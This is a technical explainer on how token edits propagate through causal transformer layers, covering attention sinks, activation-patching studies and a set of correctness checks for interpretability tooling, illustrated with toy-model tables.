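An edit to "greatest" can reach "writer", "language" and the rest of the passage only through attention. How much of the change reaches them depends on what each head copies from the edited position and on whether the edit changes where the heads attend. Most of the theory below covers only what the heads copy.

### Changed values and changed weights

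Attention responds to a small change in two ways, as we saw earlier: through changed values and through changed weights. For a larger edit, the combination of the two adds a third term. If a head's output at position j, before the matrix $W_O$, is $y_j = \sum_m a_{jm} v_m$, the exact change is

$$\Delta y_j = \sum_{m \le j} a_{jm}\,\Delta v_m \;+\; \sum_{m \le j} \Delta a_{jm}\, v_m \;+\; \sum_{m \le j} \Delta a_{jm}\,\Delta v_m .$$

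The first sum is the value term. The second is the reweighting term, which appears whenever a query or a key has changed. The third is a product of two changes, so it is negligible when the input changes very slightly but can be large when one word is swapped for another.

Suppose the scores are 2, 1 and 0, which give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the values are the single numbers 1, 4 and 2. The output is 1.82. Editing the token at position 2 raises its value from 4 to 5 and its score from 1 to 2. The weights become 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06, and the output rises to 2.94. The value term accounts for 22% of the increase, the reweighting term for 58% and the product for 20%.

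For a small edit, differentiating the softmax gives a more useful form, in which $s_{jm}$ is the score that position j gives to position m:

$$\delta y_j = \sum_{m \le j} a_{jm}\,\delta v_m + \sum_{m \le j} a_{jm}\,\delta s_{jm}\,(v_m - y_j)$$

In the first layer, a later position has the same query in both runs, and only the key and value at the edit position i differ. Both terms are proportional to $a_{ji}$, so a head that hardly attends to the edited token passes on little of a small edit. A large edit can have more effect because it can raise the attention weight itself. If a token has 1% of the attention and the edit raises its attention score by 3, its share rises to about 17%.

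From the second layer on, the query at position j can differ too. The head may then divide its attention differently among tokens that are identical in both runs, which changes its output even though the values it averages are the same.

*Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) isolates this effect in Qwen3-8B-Base, a 36-layer model. The prompts contained a name and asked the model to repeat it. One template listed three objects and a name, such as "Nobel", and asked which item was a person. The researchers stopped the other words from attending to the name but let the final position, where the answer begins, attend to it as usual. Later words can't affect the name's states, so its keys and values stayed the same.

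In two of the five templates, the model now often failed, for example by answering "Mouse" for "Nobel". The final position's attention to the name had dropped sharply in the late layers. When the researchers restored those attention weights, almost all the answers referred to the right person again. The name's value vectors were intact throughout, so tracking only changes in them would not have revealed the problem.

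### A bound from the sum over paths

The response of one state to an earlier one is a sum over all paths between them, as in the formula from Mudarisov and colleagues. Barbero and colleagues use the same sum to connect sensitivity to attention weights. They bound the response at each step of a path by the attention that step uses:

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial h_j^{L}}{\partial h_i^{0}} \right\rVert \;\le\; C^{L} \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j}\;\; \prod_{\text{steps } m \to k} \bar a_{km}, \qquad \bar a_{km} = \sum_{r} a_{km}^{r} + \delta_{km}$$

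The sum in $\bar a_{km}$ runs over the heads r of the layer. The term $\delta_{km}$ is 1 if the path stays at the same position, where the residual connection carries the difference along, and 0 otherwise. (The proof adds 1/H for each of the layer's H heads, for a total of 1, though the theorem as printed can be read as adding 1/H only once.) The constant C is an upper bound on how much the value, output and MLP weights of any layer can amplify a change.

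The main simplification is that the attention weights stay fixed. Barbero and colleagues assume that queries and keys don't depend on the values to avoid differentiating the softmax, which removes the reweighting term. The equations also leave out normalisation. Because of both simplifications, the response in a real transformer can exceed the bound. If two tokens are almost tied for a head's attention, larger query and key matrices make the head more sensitive to a small change in either token, but C doesn't include those matrices.

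The bound is also far too loose to predict the size of a difference. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 heads per layer, so the values of $\bar a_{km}$ at any position add up to 33. Over 32 layers, the path products from all starting positions add up to 33³², or about 10⁴⁸, and C can't be less than 1. The largest stretching factor that Islam and colleagues measured in this model, on one prompt, was 615.

The bound is more useful for comparing attention patterns. In the earlier toy model, which has one head, fixed weights, no MLP and only positive numbers, the bound equals the true response. The toy model can therefore illustrate what the path sum implies.

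### Over-squashing and the advantage of early tokens

Over-squashing, a term from research on graph networks, occurs when information from many places must pass through a few fixed-size vectors, so the result responds only weakly to most of its inputs. In a causal transformer the weakening is uneven, because an early token has more paths to the last position than a late one. In two layers of the four-position toy model, there are four paths from position 1 to position 4, three from position 2 and two from position 3.

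The next table splits the response at position 4 under uniform attention by the position where the nudge started. Each row gives the share from one starting position, and all the nudges are the same size.

| Nudged position | Share after 2 layers | Share after 10 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 87% |
| 2 | 19% | 9% |
| 3 | 16% | 2% |
| 4 | 39% | 1% |

After two layers, position 4 still responds most to its own embedding because of the residual connection, but after ten layers it responds almost entirely to position 1. The same happens at the other positions, so all four states become close to multiples of the same vector. Barbero and colleagues call this over-mixing. They distinguish rank collapse, in which all the states approach their average, from representational collapse, in which the last two states become nearly equal as the text grows, if the final token repeats the one before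 it. They prove that rank collapse implies representational collapse.

If attention mixed positions heavily, an edit near the start of a prompt would affect every later position, while an edit near the end would have little effect. Trained models don't reach this extreme, partly because their MLPs transform each position's state separately and their attention isn't uniform.

### What an attention sink does to the spread

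Large models give much of their attention to a token that contributes little information. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, defines an attention sink by this mismatch. The sink is usually the first token, which in many models is a special marker for the beginning of the text. On a typical prompt, almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B goes to this marker, according to Barbero and colleagues.

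The toy model can include a sink if every position from 2 onwards gives 80% of its attention to position 1 and shares the rest equally among the other tokens it can see. Position 3, for example, gives 10% to position 2 and 10% to itself. With the same edit as before, a rise of 1 at position 2, the differences are:

| | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform attention, layer 1 | 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
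| 80% sink, layer 1 | 1.2 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Uniform attention, layer 2 | 2.25 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| 80% sink, layer 2 | 1.44 | 0.23 | 0.16 |

The gap widens with depth because each step to a new position multiplies the difference by a smaller weight. At position 4, the sink reduces the difference by a factor of about 5 after two layers and about 32 after ten. The reduction is smaller when the difference is measured relative to the state, because a head that attends to an empty token also adds less to the state. If position 1 starts at 0 and the other positions at 1, the relative difference at position 4 after two layers is 0.26 with uniform attention and 0.11 with the sink.

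This protection doesn't extend to edits of the sink itself. If the edit is at position 1, the difference at position 4 after two layers is 1.02 with uniform attention and 2.56 with the sink. Real sinks have small value vectors, which avoids much of this problem. In a first-layer head of Gemma 7B that Barbero and colleagues examined, the marker's value vector was the shortest. The bound doesn't account for this because it uses the same constant for every token, so attention to a value vector near zero counts as much as attention to any other.

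The bound holds the attention weights fixed, so it leaves out the effect of changes in where the same head attends. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends to it strongly, and the apostrophe has the longest value vector. Otherwise, the head attends to the marker and adds almost nothing. Replacing another token with an apostrophe would therefore switch the head on at the next position. The old weight on that token was close to zero, so nearly all of the change would come from the two terms that contain $\Delta a$. A sink suppresses small differences as long as the head keeps attending to it, but an edit that shifts attention elsewhere can have a large effect.

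Barbero and colleagues argue that models learn sinks because sinks limit mixing, and that larger models and longer texts should therefore require stronger sinks. They found that 46% of heads in the 8B Llama 3.1 model give the marker more than 80% of their attention on average, compared with 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model. They also trained models of about 120 million parameters on equal amounts of text but with different context lengths. Sinks were almost absent at 128 tokens and much more common at longer lengths.

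Both results fit the prediction, but neither rules out other explanations for sinks. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes two explanations from the literature: a sink is a null position for heads that have nothing to attend to, or it is a place where the model stores information to retrieve later. If a sink does store information, attention to it can carry differences as well as block them. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) reviews the question from the perspective of graph networks and concludes that there are still no definitive answers.

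### The Shakespeare test with and without the marker

Barbero and colleagues tested whether sinks slow the spread of a difference by running the "greatest" and "best" versions of the Shakespeare passage through Gemma 7B, with and without the marker at the start. They plotted the difference between the two versions' states at each position and layer. Without the marker, swapping the word changed the states much more, and attention maps from four of the model's heads were much smoother.

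This evidence comes from one pair of prompts and one edit, so we can't tell from it how much the effect varies with the words, the position of the edit or the text. Removing the marker may also do more than remove the sink. Barbero and colleagues trained a small model in which the marker always came first. When they removed it, the share of heads with a sink fell from 91% to almost zero, and the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56, which means the model had largely stopped working. If removing the marker harmed Gemma in a similar way, some of the extra spread could come from that damage rather than from the missing sink.

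Results from other models suggest that repeating the Shakespeare test in Mistral 7B v0.3, with many prompt pairs, would show more cleanly whether differences spread further without a sink. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, removed the marker from four models and measured the share of heads that gave the first position more than 30% of their attention. In Mistral, the share over all layers fell from 87% to 2%, and the model still worked, with the loss improving slightly from 2.44 to 2.39. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share from the third layer up was 95% with or without the marker, so removing it would hardly test the effect of a sink.

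Peng and colleagues also explain how a sink can form without a marker. The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention output is a single value vector. Later tokens' outputs are averages of several value vectors, which are shorter when those vectors point in different directions. In the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the attention output had an average length of 0.87 at the first position and 0.59 at 64 positions later. MLPs in the first two layers detect the greater length and turn the first state into a very long vector that points in nearly the same direction whatever the token is.

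When the edit comes after the first token, the sink's key and value are the same in both runs because of prefix invariance, so the sink's contribution to a head can change only through its attention weight. An edit to the first token should spread mostly in the first two layers, before that token's state settles into the common direction. A pair of prompts that differ only in their first word would be enough to check this.

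Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) created sinks in the middle of a text by forcing the 16th token to attend only to itself (*It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*). In Llama 3.2 3B, the share of heads with a sink at that token rose from 0.1% to 74%. The effect appeared in all five models they tested, although in Mistral the share reached only 15%. Cutting attention links to study how a difference spreads can therefore distort the result, because a completely isolated token can become a sink, which then changes how differences move between other tokens.

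Sinks may also be a poor guide to spread in newer designs. Some models have a gate that lets a head output nothing, which removes the need for a sink. In these models, a head can give an edited token a lot of attention but pass on none of the difference, so an experimenter has to measure the gate as well. Other models have a learned sink that isn't a token. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) tried this and found that the first token remained the main sink in some heads.

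### Response matrices and copying

The Gemma test follows one edit through the network, while *Universal Response and Emergence of Induction in LLMs* (Luick, 2024) edits each position in turn to measure how every later position responds. Each input sequence has 128 tokens, made by repeating 64 random tokens once in the same order. Each edit shrinks the layer-0 state at one position by 5%, and the lengths of the difference vectors at all positions form one row of a response matrix. Averaging along the matrix's diagonals and over 32 sequences gives the typical response at each distance from the edit.

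In the final layer of Gemma-2-2B, the response falls off with distance from the edited token and then rises to a sharp peak 63 positions later. Suppose the sequence begins "lamp seven river", the same tokens appear again 64 positions later, and the edit is at the first "seven". The second "lamp" is then 63 positions after the edit. There, the model can predict the next token by finding the earlier "lamp" and copying what followed it. This behaviour is called induction, and it makes the state at the second "lamp" depend on the first "seven".

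In the early layers, the peak is at a distance of 64, which links the two copies of the same token. It moves to 63 mainly between layers 15 and 20 of the model's 26. GPT-2 XL shows a smooth shift between about layers 15 and 30 of 48, while in Llama 3.2 3B the peak moves back and forth several times before settling. In Gemma, attention and MLP sublayers contribute almost equally to the final response at this distance. Only attention can bring the difference to the second "lamp", but the MLPs there enlarge it.

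Luick's edit changes only the length of a state, and all three models normalise each state before attention. The first attention sublayer therefore receives nearly the same input in both runs, and little of the difference can reach other positions before the second layer. Luick scaled each layer of his maps to its own maximum, so the peak he reports in the first layer may be extremely small in absolute terms.

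The peak depends on where tokens repeat, not on which tokens they are. Luick drew the tokens at random, and the average response records only distances. It reveals a dependence that copying would produce, but it doesn't show what information the model associates with "seven" or how a state encodes that information. The peak measures a change in an internal state, so it doesn't by itself prove that the model predicts the right token. Luick tested only repeated random sequences, and he lists the lack of tests on real text as a limitation.

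For edits below 10%, doubling the edit also doubled the length of the difference at every distance and in every layer of Gemma. One minus the cosine between the clean and edited states quadrupled, as expected if the difference is small and nearly perpendicular to the state. In the final layers of all three models, the difference stayed proportional to the edit for edits from 0.05% to 5%. This agrees with what Jaca and colleagues found for small random changes to an embedding. Replacing one word with another is a much larger change and also changes the embedding's direction, so these results don't show that its effects would scale in the same way.

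### Replacing Italy with France

A difference can remain at the edit position for many layers after it stops affecting the answer. In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben Artzy and Schwartz (2024) looked for the layer where it stops affecting the answer by introducing the difference partway through the network. They asked models questions such as "What is the capital of Italy?" and, at one layer, replaced the state at "Italy" with the state at "France" from another prompt. They used 194 countries and three 32-layer models: Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Yi 6B.

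The models output "Paris" after a swap in a lower layer, but still output "Rome" after a swap in the top third of the layers. By then, the information needed for the answer had already moved from "Italy" to later positions, and the keys and values stored in the layers below the swap were still those computed from "Italy".

The architecture explains part of this result because, as Ding and colleagues point out, a swap after the last layer can't affect the answer. But the mask allows a swap at any earlier point to have an effect, so the change at about two thirds of the depth reflects what the models learned. The experiment also recorded only the answer, so it would have missed a late swap that made "Paris" somewhat more likely but not the top choice.

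Results varied by task. When Ben Artzy and Schwartz replaced the states at all earlier positions with random vectors of the same length, accuracy on capitals was unaffected in roughly the top 30% of layers. On sums of single-digit numbers, tested with the maths model Llemma 7B, the replacement was harmless only in the top 10%. Skipping attention in the upper layers reduced accuracy on the sums to chance, wherever the skipping began. With random states, Mistral's performance on a reading-comprehension test stayed below normal even when the replacement came in the last layers.

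Several later studies found a similar difference between earlier and later layers. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, ran Llama 3.1 70B on ten school maths problems and skipped one layer at a time, but only at positions up to a chosen point. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network had almost no effect on later positions, except for a few layers at the top. In Llama 3.1 8B, replacing one token's state with an average state affected the answer only in layers up to about the middle of the network. This cutoff is earlier than in the Llemma test, perhaps because they erased only one token at a time, so the other tokens could still supply the missing information.

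*From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) found that the effect of patching shifted from one position to another in smaller models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek R1. Patching a decisive token in the model's reasoning had less effect in later layers, starting at about the depth where patching the tokens just before the answer began to have an effect. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) exchanged states between versions of the same model from different stages of training, while the model judged whether a German text was written by a human or an AI. From the middle layers on, exchanging states at the question after the text transferred the change in judgment between versions, but exchanging states in the text did not. In earlier layers, the text's states contributed in one of the two models tested.

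In *Shallow Prefill, Deep Decoding*, Jeon and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B so that the tokens it generated couldn't attend to the prompt in the top eight layers. If those layers could still attend to the first-token marker, the average score on 11 benchmarks was 51.2, compared with 51.4 for a normally fine-tuned model. Without the marker, it was 49.1. Losing the marker as an attention sink seems to have hurt the late layers more than losing the prompt. Because the model could adapt during fine-tuning, the result shows that late access to the prompt is dispensable, but not that ordinary models don't use it.

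The name-copying experiments by He and colleagues show that the pattern isn't universal. They replaced the state of a placeholder token with the state of a name such as "Einstein", and let the final position attend to it only within a window of 8 to 12 consecutive layers. The model never produced the name with windows in the first half of the network, but it did with windows in the second half, including some close to the output. With the best 12-layer windows, it produced the name almost every time. The name generally appeared more often when the layers outside a 10-layer window could attend to the placeholder, which gave the model a competing token to copy.

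The tasks may explain the disagreement. To name a capital, a model has to look up a fact about Italy, which takes further layers, whereas to repeat a name it only has to fetch the token, which it can do late. He and colleagues also stopped the words in between from attending to the name, while in the Italy test those words could collect information about the country in the lower layers and pass it on. One could test whether the task alone accounts for the difference by repeating the country swap with all attention links intact and a prompt that asks for the country's name instead of its capital.

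## Checks that an interpretability method can fail

Swapping "Italy" for "France" inside a model is informative only if the code overwrites the intended state. If the code overwrote the next token's state instead, the model would still produce answers and the plotted results would still look plausible. The limits on where an edit can spread help expose such mistakes because they determine some results in advance, regardless of what the model has learned.

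### Seven checks

Several of the checks use activation patching. In *PatchLens* (2026), the code runs two prompts normally, then reruns one of them with a state from the other run, called the donor run. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) specifies that when there are several states to replace, the code replaces each one when the computation reaches it, and everything downstream uses the new values.

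The checks require the two prompts to line up token by token. The example in *PatchLens* pairs "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "The Colosseum is in", which may not line up, depending on the tokenizer. The tolerance for each item is the noise floor for the same layer and position, unless the item gives another.

1. No-edit check. Apply the method twice to the same prompt. The reports should be identical if the runs use the same batch and hardware and the method involves no randomness. If it does, the tolerance is its normal spread over repeated runs. A larger change suggests active dropout or a leftover hook, the piece of code that reads or overwrites a state during a run. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, confirm after every intervention that the hook is gone.

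2. Prefix check. Compare the method's reports on states before the edit. They should match within the noise floor. A difference suggests a shifted index, misaligned prompts, a leaking mask or a quantity that the tool computes over the whole text.

3. Later-token check. Pick a next-token prediction in the middle of a text and score every token's effect on it. Tokens after the position that makes the prediction should score zero, exactly so for gradients. A nonzero score suggests a leaking mask or the wrong target. The logits at position j predict the token at j+1, so a tool that explains the logits at j+1 by mistake can credit a word with predicting itself.

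4. Self-patch. Copy a state into the same place in an identical run. The output should stay the same to the last bit. A change suggests that the code reads and writes at different points, such as before and after normalisation, or that it rounds the state to a coarser format.

5. Full-layer patch. Copy the donor's states at all positions after one layer. Everything above that layer should match the donor run. A mismatch suggests a hook that never runs, a missed position or another route by which information reaches later layers. After layer 0, copying the state at the edit position alone should be enough, because no other state differs.

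6. Prefix patch. Copy only the donor's states before the edit. The output should not change, because these states equal the ones they replace. A change suggests a shifted index or misaligned prompts.

7. Measured-effect check. Compare an attribution score with the change in output when someone actually makes the edit or patch. The acceptable error depends on the model, the task and the size of the edit, so the experimenter should set it in advance. A mismatch can come from a bug, but a correct gradient can also describe a large edit badly.

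A hook that never runs passes the no-edit check, the self-patch and the prefix patch perfectly. Only the full-layer patch exposes it.

If the code reads and writes one position too late, the self-patch and the full-layer patch both pass. But the prefix patch, which is meant for the positions before the edit, also overwrites the edit position, and after layer 0 this turns the whole run into the donor run. If the code reads and writes one position too early, the prefix patch passes too, and the error shows up when copying the edit position after layer 0 has no effect.

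Experimenters often report the result of a patch as a recovery fraction. If M is an output score, such as the difference between two logits, then

$$R = \frac{M_{\text{edited}} - M_{\text{patched}}}{M_{\text{edited}} - M_{\text{clean}}},$$

which is 1 if the patch fully restores the clean score and 0 if it does nothing. *Refit the Probe* (2026) copied the state at the readout position after the final block, where R must be 1, and got exactly 1.000.

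A lower value of R doesn't always mean a bug. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) changed a Qwen3.6 model's answers by placing trained vectors before the prompt. Restoring all the prompt tokens after layer 35 of 40 gave R = 0.80 over 36 cases. The added vectors stayed in place, so the last five layers could still attend to them.

### A hook that reads one position too late

The toy model from earlier can illustrate the patterns that different faults produce. In that model, each layer adds to each state the mean of the states up to that position. Suppose all four clean states start at 1 and the edit raises the state at position 3 by 1. The table gives the reported differences at positions 1 to 4.

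| | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1.33, 0.25 | 0, 0, 1.78, 0.65 |
| Hook reads one position too late | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1.33, 0.25, 0 | 0, 1.78, 0.65, 0 |
| Tool normalises over the whole sequence | −0.24, −0.24, 0.51, −0.24 | −0.19, −0.19, 0.36, −0.08 | −0.14, −0.14, 0.24, 0.00 |
| Model's mask also admits the next token | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0.33, 1.25, 0.25 | 0.17, 0.86, 1.71, 0.71 |

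The late hook returns the correct numbers, but shifted by one position at every layer. Position 4 has no neighbour to its right, so this code wraps around and reads position 1. On a heatmap of 150 tokens, the shift would be easy to miss unless the plot labelled each column with its token.

The tool in the third row divides every state by the root mean square over all four positions. The edit raises this divisor, so the reported values at positions 1 and 2 fall even though the states there haven't changed.

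In the last row, the tool works but the model has the off-by-one mask described earlier, so the error appears only from layer 1 onwards. Layer 0 is the best place to start debugging because looking up embeddings doesn't mix positions. Any difference there at positions before the edited token must come from the tool or from misaligned prompts. If the model itself normalised over the whole sequence, layer 0 would be correct and all the earlier positions would change from layer 1 onwards.

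### Which checks suit which methods

| Method | Checks that can expose an error | Checks that it passes automatically or that don't apply |
|---|---|---|
| Attention maps and rollout | Prefix, later-token, measured-effect (rankings only) | No-edit, once dropout is off; all patches |
| Gradients and integrated gradients | Later-token, measured-effect | Prefix, if the explained output comes after the edit; all patches |
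| Patching and causal tracing | No-edit, later-token, all three patches | Measured-effect, because patching is itself the measurement |
| Probes and lenses | Prefix | Later-token, measured-effect, all patches |
| Feature dictionaries | Prefix, self-patch | Later-token, unless someone also attributes outputs to features |
| Verbal descriptions | No-edit, prefix | Later-token, measured-effect, all patches |

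The causal mask sets attention weights on later tokens to zero, so an attention map fails the later-token check only if the mask is broken or the code mislabels the weights, for example by swapping rows and columns. Attention rollout combines the attention maps from successive layers. It adds the identity matrix to each layer's attention matrix to represent the residual connection, rescales each row to sum to 1, and multiplies the resulting matrices together. The product still has zeros for later tokens.

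In the toy model, rollout is exact and reproduces the shares in the earlier table of responses. In a real model, it ignores the value vectors and MLPs, so it can give an attention sink a high score even if the sink's value vector is close to zero. Only the measured-effect check can reveal such errors.

A correctly computed gradient can appear to fail the prefix check. If "Shakespeare" comes before "greatest", replacing "greatest" with "best" leaves the state at "Shakespeare" unchanged, but it can change how strongly the final logit responds to that state, so the gradient at "Shakespeare" may differ between the two runs. The gradient must stay the same only if the output being explained also comes before the edit.

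Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line between two inputs and multiplies it by the difference between their embeddings. For token m, with clean embedding $x_m$ and edited embedding $\tilde x_m$, the score is

$$A_m = (\tilde x_m - x_m) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_m} f\big(x + t(\tilde x - x)\big)\, dt.$$

Integrated gradients multiplies the change in each token's embedding by the average gradient along a straight line from the original input to the edited one, so unchanged tokens automatically score zero. The useful test is completeness, which requires the edited token's score to equal the full change in output. The two can differ if the average is taken over too few steps along the line or computed at low numerical precision.

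Causal tracing is a form of patching that adds random noise to some token embeddings and then restores clean states one at a time. The code must reuse the same noise in every run, or the output will change even when the patch does nothing. Restoring states at tokens before the first noised one serves as a prefix patch that needs no extra setup, since it should leave the noised run's prediction unchanged.

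*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) patches the corrupted and uncorrupted positions separately and averages the effect per position in each group. In a causal model, patching an uncorrupted position before the first corrupted one has zero effect, because the causal mask prevents the corruption from reaching it. The average for the uncorrupted group therefore depends on where the corruption begins, and the mask accounts for part of the paper's finding that a small subset of positions carries most of the repair. Reporting the positions before the corruption separately would keep their zeros out of the average and provide a check, since a nonzero effect there would indicate an error.

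Patching can pass every check and still put the model in a state that it would never reach naturally. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists this among the method's main risks and recommends patching unrelated states as a control. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for analysing models that score responses, tries to detect such states. It fits a normal distribution to clean states, with mean μ and covariance Σ, and flags a patched state a if

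$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (a-\mu)}$$

exceeds 2. Taken literally, this threshold would flag ordinary states too. With 4,096 entries, a typical draw from the distribution has a D of about √4,096 = 64. Running the detector on clean states that played no part in the fit would reveal the problem and suggest a better threshold.

Probes and lenses take one state as input, so identical states give identical results whatever the probe has learned. If a probe or lens fails the prefix check, the fault is in how the code reads or prepares the state. A lens that uses the model's own unembedding matrix can also be tested after the last layer, where it should reproduce the model's logits. A tool that applies the final normalisation twice may fail this test.

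Most feature dictionaries also process each state separately, but Batch Top-k autoencoders don't always. In training, they keep only the largest feature values across a whole batch. If a tool does the same when analysing a prompt, a strong feature at the edited token can displace one at an earlier token, much as tokens displace one another under expert choice. Applying a fixed threshold to the feature values avoids this. A dictionary also doesn't reconstruct a state perfectly, so for the self-patch, the code should add the leftover error to the reconstruction before patching it in.

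The prefix check is most useful for verbal descriptions. Suppose a describing model receives the passage and the state at "the", just before "greatest" in one run and "best" in the other. If its description mentions greatness in one run and being the best in the other, that information must have come from the passage, because the state is the same in both. At the edited token, the experimenter can pair the edited state with the clean passage and see which one the description matches. Withholding the passage doesn't fully solve the problem, because a describing model trained on similar texts can predict the missing words.

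### When a correct score disagrees with a measured effect

Attribution patching uses one gradient to estimate the effect of many patches. If a is the current state, δ the change a patch would make and M the output score, the estimate is $\nabla M \cdot \delta$ and the true effect is $M(a+\delta) - M(a)$. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error as

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^{\top} H \delta + \Phi(\delta),$$

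where H contains the second derivatives of M, and Φ shrinks with the cube of the patch size. Most of the curvature comes from the layers after the patch. Correcting only for the nonlinearity at the patched neuron gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

The tests covered 14 combinations of model and task. The changed input had a random third token in the factual tasks and a swapped name in the name tasks. The table gives the average error on the five components with the largest measured effects, as a percentage of the range of measured effects. The corrections add the second-derivative term, either in one step or in five smaller ones.

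| Model and task | No correction | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18% | 12% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 20% | 8% | 4% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 52% | 43% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53% | 51% | 49% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 69% | 66% | 64% |

At a tolerance of 25%, uncorrected attribution patching would pass all the name tasks in the table and fail all the factual ones. On Pythia's name task, one correction doubled the error because the edit was too large for a single step.

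The errors on the factual tasks are harder to explain. For Gemma, integrated gradients along the path of the patch gave an error of 40.6%, almost the same as the five-step correction's 40.7%. Both methods should approach the measured effect as the steps get smaller. Since their results are close to each other but far from the measured effect, curvature may not be the only cause. Two other possible causes to check are limited numerical precision and a difference between the interventions that the gradient code and the patching code describe.

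Zhang and Wang also propose a warning score, the size of the second-derivative term divided by the size of the first-order estimate. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of components, including 89% of those with errors above 50%. Only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. These figures imply that about 3% of the unflagged components did too. In GPT-2, one attention head had a warning score of 1.32. The gradient underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4, so the head ranked 27th instead of 7th.

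Saturation, as in the earlier example of $1 - e^{-5x}$, can cause such underestimates. It can occur when a model is already almost certain of its answer, so that a small change barely affects the output but a large one affects it substantially.

Redundant paths make the result depend on the direction of the patch. Suppose a logit is 1 if either of two heads carries a name and 0 if neither does. Both heads carry it in the clean run and neither does in the edited run. Copying one head's output from the clean run into the edited run raises the logit from 0 to 1, but copying one head's output from the edited run into the clean run leaves it at 1. According to *PatchLens*, if a patch has no effect, the relevant information was elsewhere. That would be wrong here, because the patched head did carry the name, and the other head keeps the logit at 1 without it.

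An experimenter can distinguish a bug from curvature by shrinking the edit. If the patch moves the state only a tenth or a hundredth of the way towards the donor's, the gradient's estimate should get closer to the measured effect, until rounding error dominates. If it doesn't, the code probably has a bug.

Hu and colleagues compared gradients with patches in Qwen3-32B on 601 pairs, each consisting of a reading question and a rewrite. They measured the margin, which is the logit of the correct answer minus that of its strongest competitor in the clean run. Patching the final prompt token produced an average absolute change of 0.90 in the margin, and the gradient estimate of this change was off by 0.175. Integrating the gradient along the path reduced the error to 0.130, and doubling the number of steps changed the integral by only 0.0016.

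In exact arithmetic, the error should have fallen almost to zero. Rounding may explain the remaining error, because the model ran in bf16, where numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. If the logits were in that range, the margin could change only in steps about as large as that error.

### Why patching one position need not restore the clean answer

Patching one position leaves every other state in the edited run as it was, and later layers can still attend to those states. Hu and colleagues separate the two influences exactly. Let h and $\tilde h$ be the clean and edited states at the patched position, K and $\tilde K$ everything else that the remaining layers use, and ψ the output score. Then

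$$\psi(\tilde h, \tilde K) - \psi(h, K) = \big[\psi(\tilde h, \tilde K) - \psi(h, \tilde K)\big] + \big[\psi(h, \tilde K) - \psi(h, K)\big].$$

The first bracket is the effect of the patched position in the edited context. The second is the effect of the context, with the clean state at the patched position. The formula adds and subtracts the same quantity, so it holds for any model. The patch restores the clean score only if the second bracket is zero. This is true of a patch made after the last layer at the position where the model makes its prediction, because no other position can still affect the output.

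In the toy model, the edit at position 3 changes position 4 by 0.65 after two layers. Restoring position 4 after the first layer removes 0.31 of this change. The other 0.33 comes from the second layer, which averages in the changed state at position 3. The recovery is therefore 48%, even though the patching code is correct.

Hu and colleagues found similar gaps in real models. They used 187 multiple-choice questions that Qwen3-32B answered correctly in their original form but got wrong once rewritten. Replacing the final prompt token's state at layer 54 of 64 with its clean version corrected 80.7% of the answers, and moving it halfway to the clean version corrected 51.3%. In Gemma 4 31B, full replacement at layer 38 of 60 corrected only 4 of 24 answers. The experiments used different questions and depths, so the difference in correction rates may not come from the models themselves.

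On the 601 reading questions, rewriting the whole prompt changed the margin by 1.15 on average. Patching the rewritten prompt's final-token state into the clean run produced a change that differed from the full rewrite's by 0.39, more than twice the gradient's error in predicting the patch's effect. A gradient method that predicted the patch's effect perfectly would still leave much of the rewrite's effect unexplained.

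The split also depends on which run supplies the fixed context. The formula patches the edited run, but one could equally patch the clean run. In another test at layer 52, the position's effect differed between the two runs by an average of 0.20 in absolute value. The signed average was only 0.02 because the differences mostly cancelled, so averaging over many questions could make the choice of run seem irrelevant.

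In *Logical Judgments Under Pressure*, restoring all the prompt tokens gave a recovery of 0.80, but restoring only the answer token gave 0.05, and restoring only the tokens of the logical argument gave 0.00. Either the remaining prompt tokens carried most of the change, or several positions carried overlapping copies of it, so restoring any one group made little difference.

### Testing libraries on hand-built models

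A model with hand-set weights removes much of the ambiguity from a test, because the programmer can work out the correct result in advance. Tests on trained models can show that a method's code runs and has the right mathematical properties, but tests on hand-built models can also show whether its scores are correct. Interpreto, a library by Poché and colleagues, uses hand-built models as sanity checks for both classification and text generation. It also has unit tests for every function and tests on more than 15 model architectures.

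The toy model could serve as one such test. After two layers, the response at position 4 to a nudge at position 3 is 0.6458, so a correct gradient tool should return that number. A one-layer test could miss a shifted index, because the response at position 4 would be 0.25 whether the nudge was at position 1, 2 or 3.

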